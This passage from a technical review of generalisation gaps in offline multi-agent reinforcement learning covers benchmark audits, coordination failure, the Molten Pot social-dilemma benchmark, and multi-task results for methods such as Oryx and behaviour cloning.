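The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 if the recorded action is worth less than V(s), and 0 otherwise. The setting τ lies between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 give more weight to the better actions. At τ = 0.9, a recorded action that is better than V(s) counts nine times as much as one that is worse. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, their plain average is 5 but V(s) is 9. The target for Q becomes r + γ · V(s′), with no maximum over actions. The policy then imitates the recorded actions with weights exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))), as described in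 *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025). At β = 0 this is plain behaviour cloning, and a larger β gives more weight to the better actions.

None of the three objectives accounts for scenarios outside the data. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an accurate Q-learner of either type would always defect, earning 50 in training and 14 in the test. If the behaviour policy had tossed a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, behaviour cloning would copy the coin toss and earn 40 on average against the recorded partner. Against tit-for-tat it would average 4 in the first round and 2.25 in each of the other nine, or 24.25 in total. This cruder method does worse in training but better in the test, and its gap is less than half as large, because the coin toss exploits the recorded partner less.

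### What several agents add

With several agents, a standard update uses the value of a joint action in which every agent follows its new policy. If each of seven agents independently has a 50% chance of repeating its recorded action, all seven match the recording less than 1% of the time.

*Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2026) changes the actions of only one or a few agents at a time and keeps the recorded actions for the rest. It proves that the mismatch with the data grows at most linearly with the number of agents changed, provided the agents acted independently when the data were recorded. The benefit depends on that independence. In a simulated navigation task, the version that changes one agent at a time scored 77.7 on data from random play, against 62.2 for the multi-agent conservative method from 2023. But on expert data, where the agents' actions are closely coordinated,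 it scored 97.2 against 112. The full algorithm therefore varies how many agents' actions it changes, according to how uncertain the value estimates are.

Accurate values are not enough to prevent another failure, in which agents that update separately settle on a combination nobody played. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, study it in games with a single move. Agents x and y each choose a number, a_x and a_y, and share a reward given by a polynomial:

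R(a_x, a_y) = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij · a_x^i · a_y^j

The coefficients c_ij define the game. Setting c₁₁ to 1 and all the others to 0 gives R = a_x · a_y. If a_x and a_y must lie between −1 and 1, the agents do best by both choosing 1 or both choosing −1, for a reward of 1. The worst reward, −1, comes when one agent chooses 1 and the other chooses −1.

Let θ_x and θ_y be the numbers that the two policies currently choose. Agent x should raise its number when its partner's is positive and lower it when its partner's is negative. In online play, the partner's number is θ_y. In the approach that Tilbury and colleagues call "Best Response Under Data", agent x uses the number its partner chose in the recording. Take three invented recordings:

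| Recorded a_x | Recorded a_y | Reward | Push on θ_x | Push on θ_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.48 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Mean | | | −0.3 | +0.4 |

Both policies start at 0.5, which earns 0.25. If each step moves them by a tenth of the mean push, θ_x falls by 0.03 and θ_y rises by 0.04. After 50 steps they have reached −1 and 1, and earn the lowest possible reward. The recordings contain no case where x chose a negative number while y chose a positive one. Online, the same two policies would have pushed each other up to 1.

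The learner in this example knows the reward formula exactly, so overestimation does not affect the result. More data would not necessarily help either. Even if the recordings covered the whole range of combinations, the result would be the same as long as the mean of a_x stayed positive and the mean of a_y stayed negative. *CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case, in which the multi-agent algorithm MADDPG settled on a poor result although the data covered the whole action space.

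Tilbury and colleagues respond by sampling recordings more often when their joint action resembles what the agents would do now. When both policies are at 0.5, the first row of the table is the closest match, and training on it raises both numbers. Hedman and colleagues instead train a generative model on the recordings to produce synthetic episodes that fit the current joint policy, so the partner's actions in the training data change as the partner learns. This resolved the failure in their polynomial games. Partial action replacement does not address the failure directly, because each policy update in Jin and Montana's algorithm still combines one agent's new action with the others' recorded actions, as in the table.

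Coordination failure can also go unnoticed in a generalisation gap, because it may lower training and test scores alike.

### Shared recordings, and tests on the same task

By 2023, researchers had proposed several algorithms for offline multi-agent learning, but had mostly tested them on datasets they had made themselves. Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues (2023), in *Off-the-Grid MARL*, released a shared collection of datasets called OG-MARL. Each task had recordings at three skill levels, labelled Good, Medium and Poor, plus a Replay set that mixed all three. The tasks had between 2 and 27 agents and included simulated robots, train networks, energy management and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit is a separate agent with a limited view. Most of the recordings came from trained agents, but one dataset came from people playing a game with knights,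 archers and zombies.

With OG-MARL, a researcher picks a task, such as a StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines, trains a policy on recordings of that battle and scores it in the same battle. This gives an in-distribution return but no out-of-distribution return to subtract from it. Formanek and colleagues added a newer version of the StarCraft battles, which varies from one episode to the next, with generalisation in mind. Its recordings and test still use the same scenario, for example five Terran units against five.

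The same-task results were not very reliable. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) examined five prominent papers. All five compared their methods with a multi-agent version of conservative Q-learning, but the algorithms under that name differed markedly, and the papers often gave little detail or no code. The papers had no StarCraft battle in common. Four used five training runs per result, and the other did not report a number.

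Formanek and colleagues then trained simple baselines on the original datasets, where they could obtain them, and compared the results with the published scores. They used ten training runs per result and 32 test episodes per run. A baseline matched or beat the best published result on 35 of 47 datasets. The 35 include ties, where the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing only the best baseline on each dataset also favours the simple methods somewhat. The result is still strong evidence that much of the reported progress did not come from better algorithms.

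In one battle between two teams of eight marines, the ranking even depended on when training stopped. A value-learning method led behaviour cloning after 25,000 updates but trailed it after 50,000. A researcher who watches test scores during training can therefore choose a stopping point that favours their method, so Formanek and colleagues recommend fixing the training budget in advance. Their protocol also includes several environments, several scenarios in each, and both good and mixed data, but no scenarios outside the training data.

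Formanek and colleagues compared baselines on nine StarCraft datasets, testing each policy on the task that produced its data. Independent Q-learners with the conservative penalty, which learn from rewards, had a higher mean return than behaviour cloning, which does not use rewards, on eight of the nine datasets. The difference was statistically significant on five. On the Medium recordings of five marines fighting six, the Q-learners scored 15.78 and behaviour cloning scored 10.92, out of a maximum of roughly 20.

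In a second audit, *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2026) examined the datasets. Of the 13 papers they surveyed, ten had generated at least some of their own data, and only three reported how much the returns varied. They also closely matched two sets of recordings of the same battle, five marines against six. Each set had 4,992 episodes, a mean return of 12.05 and a standard deviation of 4.36, and their histograms looked identical, but the same algorithm reached clearly different scores on the two.

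To look for a reason, they measured the share of recorded pairs of state and joint action that were unique, which was 10% in one dataset and 83% in the other. Across the combined datasets, however, greater variety correlated weakly with lower scores for both algorithms they could compare. These correlations mix different battles and sources of data, so they do not establish that variety lowered the scores. They do make it risky to compare generalisation gaps from two papers that used different recordings, even if the return statistics match. Formanek and colleagues converted 88 existing datasets to one format so that later experiments could at least start from the same data.

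### 2024: a held-out split for single-agent offline learning

The gap was first measured in single-agent games and tasks. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) introduced what they describe as the first benchmark for generalisation in offline learning. They used two environments. Procgen is a set of 16 two-dimensional video games in which a number, the seed, determines each level's layout and appearance. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written instruction.

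| | Procgen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between training and test | Level, including its layout and dynamics | Instruction, and therefore the reward |
| Training set | 200 levels (seeds 0 to 199) | 398 instructions |
| Validation set | 50 levels (seeds 200 to 249) | 54 instructions |
| Test set | Levels from seed 250 upwards, 100 test episodes | 500 instructions |
| Main data, per game for Procgen | 1 million steps from an expert, or 1 million from a mixture | 452 human demonstrations, including those for validation |

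Mediratta and colleagues trained an agent online for 25 million steps in each Procgen game, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The finished agent supplied the expert data. The mixed data combined equal amounts of play from this agent and from an earlier copy whose average return was half as high, so the overall average was about three quarters of the expert's. They also made an expert dataset of 10 million steps and a log of all 25 million training steps. For WebShop, they made datasets of 100 to 10,000 episodes from an agent trained by imitation.

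The Procgen comparison covered six methods: behaviour cloning, conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, batch-constrained Q-learning, the decision transformer and a transformer version of behaviour cloning. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that are likely enough under the recorded behaviour. The decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the episode so far and the return still to be earned. The transformer version of behaviour cloning leaves out the return. WebShop's long texts and changing sets of actions ruled out implicit Q-learning and both transformer methods, so only the other three were tested there.

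Mediratta and colleagues trained each method offline but chose its settings and stopping point by letting it play the validation levels. This gave the offline methods some help that a user with only recordings would lack.

Agents trained on the expert data earned these returns in four of the games, averaged over five training runs. Each cell lists the return on training levels, the return on test levels and, in brackets, the gap between them.

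| Game | Average return in the recordings | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.53 | 8.27, 4.91 (3.36) | 1.89, 0.98 (0.91) | 5.22, 2.33 (2.89) |
| Miner | 12.46 | 12.36, 7.85 (4.51) | 6.98, 2.21 (4.77) | 8.48, 1.66 (6.82) |
| Bossfight | 8.10 | 7.16, 5.87 (1.29) | 8.57, 8.13 (0.44) | 8.45, 7.62 (0.83) |
| Starpilot | 27.69 | 20.91, 17.69 (3.22) | 26.36, 22.42 (3.94) | 24.11, 22.88 (1.23) |

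In Climber, conservative Q-learning has the smallest gap and by far the lowest test return, because it learned little even on the training levels. Behaviour cloning has a larger gap, but its test return is five times as high.

Behaviour cloning had the highest mean test return of the six methods in 12 of the 16 games with expert data and in nine with mixed data. Some of these leads were tiny, such as 2.84 against 2.82 in Leaper. In Bigfish, Bossfight, Fruitbot and Starpilot, a value-learning method came first with both kinds of data. Behaviour cloning also had the highest aggregate scores on training and test levels. On WebShop, it had the highest average score on both sets of instructions and the highest success rate on the test set.

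This ranking did not hold when Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single Procgen level. With expert data from that level, most methods did about as well as PPO in most games. With mixed data, the value-learning methods usually matched or beat behaviour cloning, as in earlier research. Single-level results therefore poorly predicted which method would do best after training on many levels.

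Mediratta and colleagues suggest that caution about unrecorded actions hurts performance in unfamiliar states, while behaviour cloning can act as it would in the most similar recorded state. This cannot be the whole explanation, because with expert data behaviour cloning also beat all three value-learning methods on the training levels in 12 of the 16 games. With mixed data, the average gap was similar for all six methods. Much of behaviour cloning's advantage came from learning the 200 training levels better, and the results do not show that its performance dropped less on new levels.

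The other main finding is that all six offline methods did worse on average on new levels than PPO, which learns online. In more than half of the games, the offline reinforcement learning methods could not reach PPO's test return. All the methods used the same 200 training levels, but PPO had 25 million steps of its own play, while the offline methods had 1 million recorded steps. The comparison therefore does not separate two advantages of learning online, choosing what to try and having more experience.

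Increasing the expert data from 1 million to 10 million steps raised training and test returns slightly but left the gap between them about the same. Policies trained on samples of up to 10 million steps from PPO's training log performed very poorly, with normalised scores close to or below zero even on the training levels.

More levels helped much more. Mediratta and colleagues kept the data at 1 million steps and increased the number of training levels in stages from 200 to 100,000. Training returns hardly changed, while test returns rose and the gap shrank for every method. However, they trained a new PPO agent on each set of levels to produce the recordings, so the datasets with more levels also came from experts trained on more levels. Some of the benefit may be due to the experts' behaviour.

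WebShop provides weaker evidence about the gap. Mediratta and colleagues measured the training score on 500 instructions from WebShop's training set, but the training demonstrations covered only 398 instructions. If the 500 were all different, at least 102 had no recorded episode in the training data and so were not in-distribution in the sense used here. The test set also did not hold out whole product categories. Both choices would tend to make the gap look smaller than a stricter split would.

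The advantage of behaviour cloning found in 2024 may apply only to these datasets and these versions of the algorithms, and multi-agent work from 2026 has contested it. Procgen and WebShop also have no co-players, so neither tests how well a policy performs with a partner that responds differently from those in its recordings.

### Offline transfer between multi-agent tasks

Meanwhile, some multi-agent researchers had begun to hold out whole tasks. MADT (2021), a multi-agent decision transformer, learned from recorded StarCraft battles before practising online, and was also tested on battles left out of the recordings, with little or no practice on them. ODIS (2023) learned reusable coordination skills from recordings of a few battles and was tested, without further training, on battles with different numbers of units. HiSSD (2025) was also tested on battles with new numbers of agents and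 opponents, but it learned some skills common to all tasks and others specific to each. In all three, one method trained the whole team and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy, so the tests changed the battle without introducing unfamiliar teammates. Changing the number of units can also make a battle harder to win, so a lower win rate may not be due to poor generalisation alone.

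## 2026: Molten Pot brings scenario splits to offline social dilemmas

Molten Pot's policies learn from recordings, as in offline research, and some of its tests use scenarios kept out of those recordings, as in Melting Pot. Its games, like Clean Up, are mixed-motive, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. According to the paper's abstract, standard offline benchmarks treat the environment as non-social, and multi-agent benchmarks cover only fully cooperative games with fixed background agents. The StarCraft tests of offline transfer fit this second description.

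Claude Formanek, the first author of the two audits of offline research described above, presented the benchmark in an online seminar on 21 May 2026. The abstract appears without authors or a track on the site of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference held in July. In Hugging Face's *icml 2026*, a table of the conference programme, the web addresses of main-conference papers contain the word "poster". Molten Pot's address lacks that word, so it may be a workshop paper. In August, Formanek won the Best Poster Award for Molten Pot at a summer school, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *'Cooperative AI Summer School 2026' Event Recap* (2026), which mentions no co-authors.

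No full paper, code or dataset seems to have been public by early October 2026. The public description consists mainly of the abstract and the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar announcement, *Benchmarking Offline RL in Mixed-Motive Social Settings* (2026). Neither includes returns for any scenario, the names of the five substrates or four algorithms, the exact splits, or details of how the behaviour policies were trained.

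The benchmark has 47 scenarios, averaging just over nine per substrate, and about a terabyte of recordings, averaging roughly 21 gigabytes per scenario. Judging by the two closely matched StarCraft datasets of Formanek and colleagues, the amount of data is a poor guide to how much a policy can learn from it.

### Three settings

| Setting | Training recordings | Test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
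| 1. Single scenario | One scenario | The same scenario | Learning from recordings when incentives are mixed |
| 2. Pooled | All scenarios of a substrate | The same scenarios, with no label for the partners | Working out what kind of partner is present |
| 3. Held-out | Some scenarios | Other scenarios, which differ by a particular social shift | Coping with a social situation missing from the recordings |

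In the single-scenario setting, the background population never changes, so a policy can treat it as part of the environment. The policy can also exploit its partners' weaknesses without lowering its score, as the policy that always defects did with its training partner in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A low score in this setting suggests a problem with the recordings or the game itself rather than with generalisation.

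The pooled setting removes that comfort. Suppose the recordings of the prisoner's dilemma come half from games with the partner that always cooperates and half from games with tit-for-tat. A learner that ignores the history of the game will find that defections meet with retaliation about half of the time. It therefore learns to play against an average partner that does not exist. A policy that remembers what its partner did can do better:

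| Policy | Return against "always cooperate" | Return against tit-for-tat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 32 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Defect, cooperate, then act on the partner's second move | 48 | 31 | 39.5 |
| Best play when told who the partner is | 50 | 32 | 41 |

The policy in the third row defects in the first round and earns 5 with either partner. It cooperates in the second round, earning 3 if the partner is the unconditional cooperator and 0 if it is tit-for-tat, which retaliates. The partner's second move therefore identifies it. Against the unconditional cooperator, the policy defects for the remaining eight rounds and earns another 40. Against tit-for-tat, it cooperates for seven rounds and defects in the last, earning another 26. No policy can average more than 39.5 without a label, which is at least 1.5 points below the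 best average with one, and policies that ignore their partner's moves fall much further short.

Memory may therefore determine how well an algorithm does in this setting. An algorithm that acts only on the current image could do badly however well it handles unrecorded actions. In Clean Up, even a policy with memory may need 200 steps to tell a free rider from a partner that eats first and cleans later.

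In the held-out setting, the training and test scenarios are disjoint, and each split isolates a specific social shift. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives role changes and reciprocity thresholds as examples. A reciprocity threshold is the amount of cooperation a partner must see before it cooperates too. "Role" could refer to the roles of Melting Pot 2.0, such as preferring red or green berries, or to a move from the resident majority to a visiting minority. These would be quite different tests, because a change of berry preference alters the focal player's rewards, so recordings of a red-preferring player contain no examples of what a green-preferring player earns. Moving from majority to minority does not change the rewards but reduces how much the focal group can achieve by itself.

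The three settings are more informative if a researcher scores the same scenario in all of them. Suppose a policy earns 35 in a scenario after training on it alone, 30 after training on the whole pool, and 20 after training on a pool without it. The drop from 35 to 30 comes from using one unlabelled policy for many partners. The drop from 30 to 20 comes from having no recordings of this scenario, provided the two pools are otherwise comparable in size and quality. Scoring the same scenario each time holds its difficulty constant, whereas a difference in mean return between two sets of scenarios can also reflect how hard each set is. Molten Pot's design seems to allow this comparison, though its abstract does not mention it.

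### What Molten Pot found, as far as the public record goes

The abstract reports "clear limitations" in how well current methods learn robust social strategies from offline data alone. The seminar announcement goes further, describing a significant "social robustness gap" in which algorithms that may achieve high returns often fail when the social dynamics shift. Neither text indicates which shifts produced large gaps.

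The ten-round example makes the direction of the finding plausible, but "often fail" could describe several results that call for different remedies. The policies may have kept behaving in ways that suited their old partners, or the test scenarios may have offered less reward to everyone. If the four algorithms had no memory, they may have failed to recognise partners that were already in the recordings. Telling these explanations apart would require the returns and some reference for what is achievable in each test scenario.

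### An illustration: splitting Clean Up by reciprocity threshold

The example below uses the Clean Up scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues documented to show how such a split works. The split is not taken from Molten Pot, and all its returns are invented.

Scenarios 4 and 6 each have six focal players and one background player. They differ only in how many others must be cleaning before the background player joins in, which is two in scenario 4 and three in scenario 6. A researcher could therefore isolate the effect of this threshold by training on recordings from scenario 4 and testing on scenario 6.

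Suppose the seven players together eat 150 apples per episode when two of them clean, 240 when three clean and 210 when four clean, and that the players who are not cleaning eat equal shares. The total falls with a fourth cleaner because only three players are left to pick apples.

| Focal players who clean | Scenario 4 (threshold of two) | Scenario 6 (threshold of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The background player helps; focal return 240 / 6 = 40 | It eats instead; focal return 120 / 6 = 20 |
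| Three | It helps; focal return 210 / 6 = 35 | It helps; focal return 210 / 6 = 35 |

In scenario 6, a team with two cleaners loses twice. The river is dirtier, and the background player eats 30 of the 150 apples.

If a team earns most with two cleaners in scenario 4, an accurate offline learner trained on that scenario will send two players to the river. It earns 40 in training and 20 when tested on scenario 6, so its gap is 20. The best team would earn 35 in scenario 6, so 5 points of the gap come from the harder scenario and 15 from not sending a third cleaner.

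A team that always sends three cleaners has no generalisation gap, but the recorded rewards don't favour it. A more flexible team would send two and add a third if the background player did not join in. The zero-shot rule of Leibo and colleagues allows this plan, since a policy may still react to what it observes, but the recordings from scenario 4 don't reward it. A split with one threshold in training mostly measures whether the learned behaviour happens to suit the next partner. Testing whether a policy can adapt requires training recordings in which adapting increases reward, and therefore partners with several thresholds.

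### One shift or several

Scenarios split by threshold can also differ in other ways. Three Clean Up scenarios have background players that wait for three others, but they differ in the number of players on each side.

| Training scenario | Test scenario | Threshold | Background players | Focal players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 6 → 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 6 → 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 6 → 5 |
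| 4 | 7 | 2 → 3 | 1 → 5 | 6 → 2 |

Training on scenario 4 and averaging the test returns over scenarios 5, 6 and 7 would mix the effect of a change in threshold with the effects of changes in focal group size. A low return in scenario 7, where there are too few focal players to reach the threshold, might have little to do with what the policy learned about reciprocity.

Two changes can also interact. With the invented apple counts, the team that always sends two cleaners earns 20 in scenario 6 and 18 in scenario 5, where a second background player eats without helping. Adding a background player therefore seems to lower the return by 2. But if both background players had a threshold of two, both would help clean, and the three focal players who eat would collect 210 apples. Averaged over all five focal players, the return would be 210 / 5 = 42, which is 2 more than in scenario 4. The effect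 of the extra player changes sign with the threshold, and a researcher can discover this only by testing all four combinations of player count and threshold. The nine documented scenarios don't include two background players with a threshold of two, so somebody would have to build that one.

With about nine scenarios per substrate, a split that isolates one shift may leave only one or two scenarios on each side, so a single unusual bot can determine the gap. Broader splits average over more partners but make the cause of a failure harder to find.

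Outside offline learning, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) makes a similar distinction for agents built on large language models. It separates generalisation to new substrates from generalisation to new co-players, and tests the latter with the focal agent as both resident and visitor. Reporting the two separately matters because a policy may perform well in a new game but poorly with new co-players, or the reverse.

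### Near and far test scenarios

How much the test scenarios differ from the training scenarios also affects how a gap should be interpreted. Suppose the training recordings include partners with thresholds of two and four, and the test partner has a threshold of three. A team that always sends four cleaners will get the partner's help without adapting. A small gap would then be weak evidence that the policy can adapt to its partners.

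A test partner with a threshold of five would reveal that team's weakness, because four cleaners would no longer be enough to get its help. But at a threshold of six, all six focal players would have to clean to get help from one background player, leaving none to eat, so the best team would ignore the background player. Moving the test further from the training scenarios makes it harder to pass by luck, but it may also reduce the return that any policy can achieve, and both effects increase the raw gap.

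An extreme case is holding out a whole game. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains on five of six Melting Pot games, which include Clean Up, Stag Hunt and Chicken, and tests on the sixth. If a policy fails when Clean Up is held out, it may have misread the other players, or it may never have learned that the river affects the apples. This test therefore covers more of what a policy might face, but it is a weak measure of social generalisation in particular.

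Researchers also have to decide where the test partners come from. If test partners come from the same source as the training partners, the two sets may be too alike, as the organisers of the 2023 contest suspected of theirs. *PopGen* (2026) uses language models to generate varied training partners, but its test partners are fixed scripts with clearly distinct behaviours, specified in advance without language models. This prevents the method from scoring well merely because one generator produced both sets, and stops researchers from choosing test partners that make their results look better. Still, scripts cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to write, and real partners may change their minds in ways that no script does.

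### Whether the recordings reveal how partners respond

A clean split can still test something impossible if the partner's rule can't be inferred from the training recordings. Suppose every recording of scenario 4 comes from a skilled team that sends exactly two players to clean, so the background player helps throughout. These recordings fit a partner with a threshold of two, a partner with a threshold of one, and a partner that always cleans equally well.

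The best response differs in each case. If the partner always cleans, the team might earn more by sending fewer players to the river, but a partner with a threshold of two would then stop helping. No algorithm can distinguish these cases from the recordings, because they contain no episode with fewer than two focal cleaners. An algorithm that is pessimistic about unrecorded actions would keep the team at two cleaners, which is safe in scenario 4 but fails in scenario 6.

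Expert recordings may therefore have high returns but be poor data for learning about partners. Recordings from early in training, when a team makes many mistakes, are more likely to show what the partner does when nobody cleans, or when one player does. If a benchmark offers only expert data, its scores partly reflect how little the experts experimented.

Pooling the recordings of several experts can even mislead a learner. A dataset might contain equal numbers of episodes from scenarios 4 and 6, each played by a team trained for that scenario. The scenario 4 team sends two cleaners and earns 40, while the scenario 6 team sends three and earns 35. The background player helps in every recording. A value-learning method that cannot tell the partners apart at the start of an episode will assign a higher value to two cleaners than to three. It then sends two in both scenarios, earning 40 in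 scenario 4 but 20 in scenario 6, an average of 30.

Behaviour cloning would send two cleaners half the time and three the other half, and earn 32.5 on average. A team that always sent three would earn 35 in both scenarios. The value-learning method does worst because the recordings never show two cleaners failing to win over the more demanding partner. In a real benchmark, such a result could be mistaken for a weakness of value learning when it comes from how the experts produced the data.

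Nguyen and Wellman (2026) describe a related limit in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which looks for equilibria in mixed-motive games. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by switching strategies alone, so checking one requires knowing what every such switch would earn, including switches that nobody recorded. Since a dataset may cover only a small fraction of a game's dynamics, they conclude that it is generally infeasible even to verify that a proposed solution is an equilibrium.

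They address this by adding pessimism to PSRO, an algorithm that builds a set of strategies by repeatedly adding new responses to the current ones. In their experiments, this method found solutions with lower regret than earlier offline approaches did. Regret here means what players could gain by switching strategies, not a shortfall in a held-out scenario. Pessimism can help a learner avoid strategies that its data do not support, but it cannot supply the missing episodes that show when a partner will stop cooperating.

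## 2026: more varied training tasks narrow the gap in cooperative games

The public texts on Molten Pot contain no returns, but detailed scores on held-out tasks are now available for cooperative games. In September 2026, Hidaoui and colleagues reported how policies trained on recordings of up to ten tasks performed on tasks absent from those recordings. They varied the number of training tasks, the number of recorded steps and the network size.

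One policy controls the whole team and a fixed program controls any enemies, as in the StarCraft tests of offline transfer. The tests therefore change the layout and team size without introducing unfamiliar teammates.

### Four environments, 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks

| Environment | What the team does | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Each agent draws a path to its own target, and the paths become permanent obstacles | 10, on grids 12 to 39 cells wide, with 3 to 13 agents | 11, on grids 42 to 72 cells wide, with 18 to 45 agents |
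| RWARE | Robots fetch requested goods from shelves, and any collision ends the episode | 8, in four layouts, with 2 to 8 robots | 12, in eight layouts, with 16 or 32 robots |
| SMAX | Marines fight marines in a simplified StarCraft | 5, from 3 against 3 to 10 against 10 | 7, from 4 against 4 to 13 against 15 |
| LBF | Agents collect food that may require the combined levels of several agents | 5, on grids 8 to 16 cells wide, with 2 to 5 agents | 4, on grids 12 to 17 cells wide, with 3 to 8 agents |

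Some of these test tasks are much further from the training tasks than others. In SMAX, four marines against four falls between two training battles in size, whereas 13 against 15 is larger than any training battle. Every RWARE test has at least twice as many robots as the largest training team. Every Connector test has a larger grid and a larger team than any training task, but agents occupy about 0.9% to 1.1% of the cells, within the training range of 0.9% to 2.8%. Since each agent sees other agents' paths only in its own neighbourhood, its observations in a much larger grid may still resemble those from training.

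The recordings come from Sable, an online multi-agent learner introduced in *Sable* (2025). Hidaoui and colleagues recorded it while it learned each training task, which gave about 4 million steps per task in LBF, 10 million in Connector and 50 million in SMAX. In RWARE they saved the same number of episodes for each task, but episodes are shorter in crowded warehouses because robots collide more often. The RWARE data therefore has 7.5 million steps for two robots in the small warehouse but only 2.5 million for eight robots in the medium one.

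### One network and three losses

All three offline methods use Sable's network, a sequence model with a memory of earlier steps. It picks the agents' actions one after another:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | h) = π(a₁ | h) · π(a₂ | h, a₁) · … · π(aₙ | h, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here h is the history of the team's observations and actions. Because the second agent's choice depends on the first's, the two can avoid incompatible actions. In a game that rewards two agents for choosing the same sign, the second can match the first.

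In *Oryx*, Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) tested this in a small maze. Two agents each choose a colour, briefly see where the goal of that colour is, and then try to reach it without blocking each other. They succeed only if they choose different colours and remember where to go. After training on recordings that were mostly failures, their method, Oryx, succeeded 99% of the time. It succeeded 58% of the time without memory, and never succeeded without sequential action selection.

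The methods of Hidaoui and colleagues differ in the loss they minimise. BC-Sable uses behaviour cloning, and CQL-Sable adds the penalty from conservative Q-learning. Like implicit Q-learning, Oryx estimates values from recorded actions only and gives the better ones more weight when it imitates them:

L(π) = −E_D[(1/Z) · exp(A/α) · log π(a | h)]

The advantage A is how much more the recorded action is worth than the policy's average action, and Z normalises the weights. With α at 0.1, as in these experiments, an action with an advantage of 0.1 gets 2.7 times the weight of an average one.

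The network receives no task label and has to infer the task from what the agents observe. Zeros fill the places of absent agents, and the order of the agents changes at random with every update. Each batch of 480 samples is split equally among the training tasks, so the eight RWARE tasks contribute 60 samples each. When Hidaoui and colleagues instead drew each batch from a single random task, test performance on RWARE fell by about 37%.

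The researchers trained every configuration three times and scored the best checkpoint over 320 episodes on each test task. They then divided its return by the return that online Sable reached after training on that task, so a score of 1 means the offline policy did as well on an unfamiliar task as Sable did after training on it. They do not say whether they chose the best checkpoint by its training score or its test score. Choosing by test score would somewhat inflate the results.

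### Adding tasks, adding steps and enlarging the network

Policies trained on a single task did well on it and poorly on the held-out tasks. As Hidaoui and colleagues added training tasks, test scores rose in all four environments before levelling off, although the performance of CQL-Sable on LBF fell. Averaged over the three methods, the largest improvement in test score over single-task training was 5.4-fold on RWARE, 1.3-fold on LBF, 2.9-fold on Connector and 3.2-fold on SMAX, with a mean of 3.2-fold across the four environments.

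These ratios compare two test scores, so they are not generalisation gaps. They are not a good guide to the size of the improvement either, because a very low starting score produces a large ratio. Dividing the mean multi-task score by the ratio gives a rough idea of the starting score:

| Environment | Mean test score, all training tasks | Ratio | Implied single-task score | Implied rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
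| RWARE | 0.541 | 5.4 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| LBF | 0.721 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Connector | 0.765 | 2.9 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| SMAX | 0.833 | 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The last two columns are approximate because the ratios use the largest gain and the scores come from training on the full set of tasks. Even so, RWARE has by far the largest ratio, but probably not the largest rise.

On RWARE, the training score fell as the test score rose. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the fall to the difficulty of fitting several complex warehouses with one network of fixed size. Part of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from worse performance on the training tasks rather than better play on new ones. Suppose the training score was 0.90 with one task and 0.70 with eight. With the implied test scores above, the gap would shrink from 0.80 to 0.16. Of that 0.64 reduction, 0.44 would come from better test performance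 and 0.20 from worse training performance.

The RWARE datasets come in three sizes, from 48 million to 246 million steps over all eight tasks. More recordings of the same tasks raised the training score, but the test score levelled off, so the gap would widen even though the policies were no worse on new tasks. Mediratta and colleagues had also found that extra steps helped much less than extra levels. When Hidaoui and colleagues added a task, they also added its recordings, so the amount of data grew with the number of tasks. The results with larger datasets make it unlikely that the extra data explains the improvement on RWARE, but there is no such check for the other three environments.

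Larger networks improved both training and test performance. On RWARE, both rose steadily as the network grew from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters, while in the other, easier environments they levelled off at smaller sizes. Formanek and colleagues had found that the smallest of these network widths worked best for training on a single task, so the benefit of a larger network seems to depend on having several tasks to learn.

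Hidaoui and colleagues also watched one trained policy in two versions of the medium warehouse. In a training task with two robots, the policy sent them quickly through the aisles to find the requested shelves. No training task had more than eight robots, but in a test task with 32, the policy moved robots that had finished to the bottom right corner, out of the others' way.

### Whether using rewards beats behaviour cloning

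Hidaoui and colleagues present their results as a contrast to the single-agent findings of 2024, in which behaviour cloning generalised best. These are their mean test scores, with standard errors, after training on all the tasks:

| Method | RWARE | LBF | Connector | SMAX | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.587 ± 0.054 | 0.803 ± 0.026 | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.73 ± 0.012 | 0.752 ± 0.023 |
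| CQL-Sable | 0.620 ± 0.066 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.668 ± 0.018 | 0.89 ± 0.027 | 0.697 ± 0.024 |
| BC-Sable | 0.415 ± 0.050 | 0.797 ± 0.030 | 0.775 ± 0.004 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.718 ± 0.027 |

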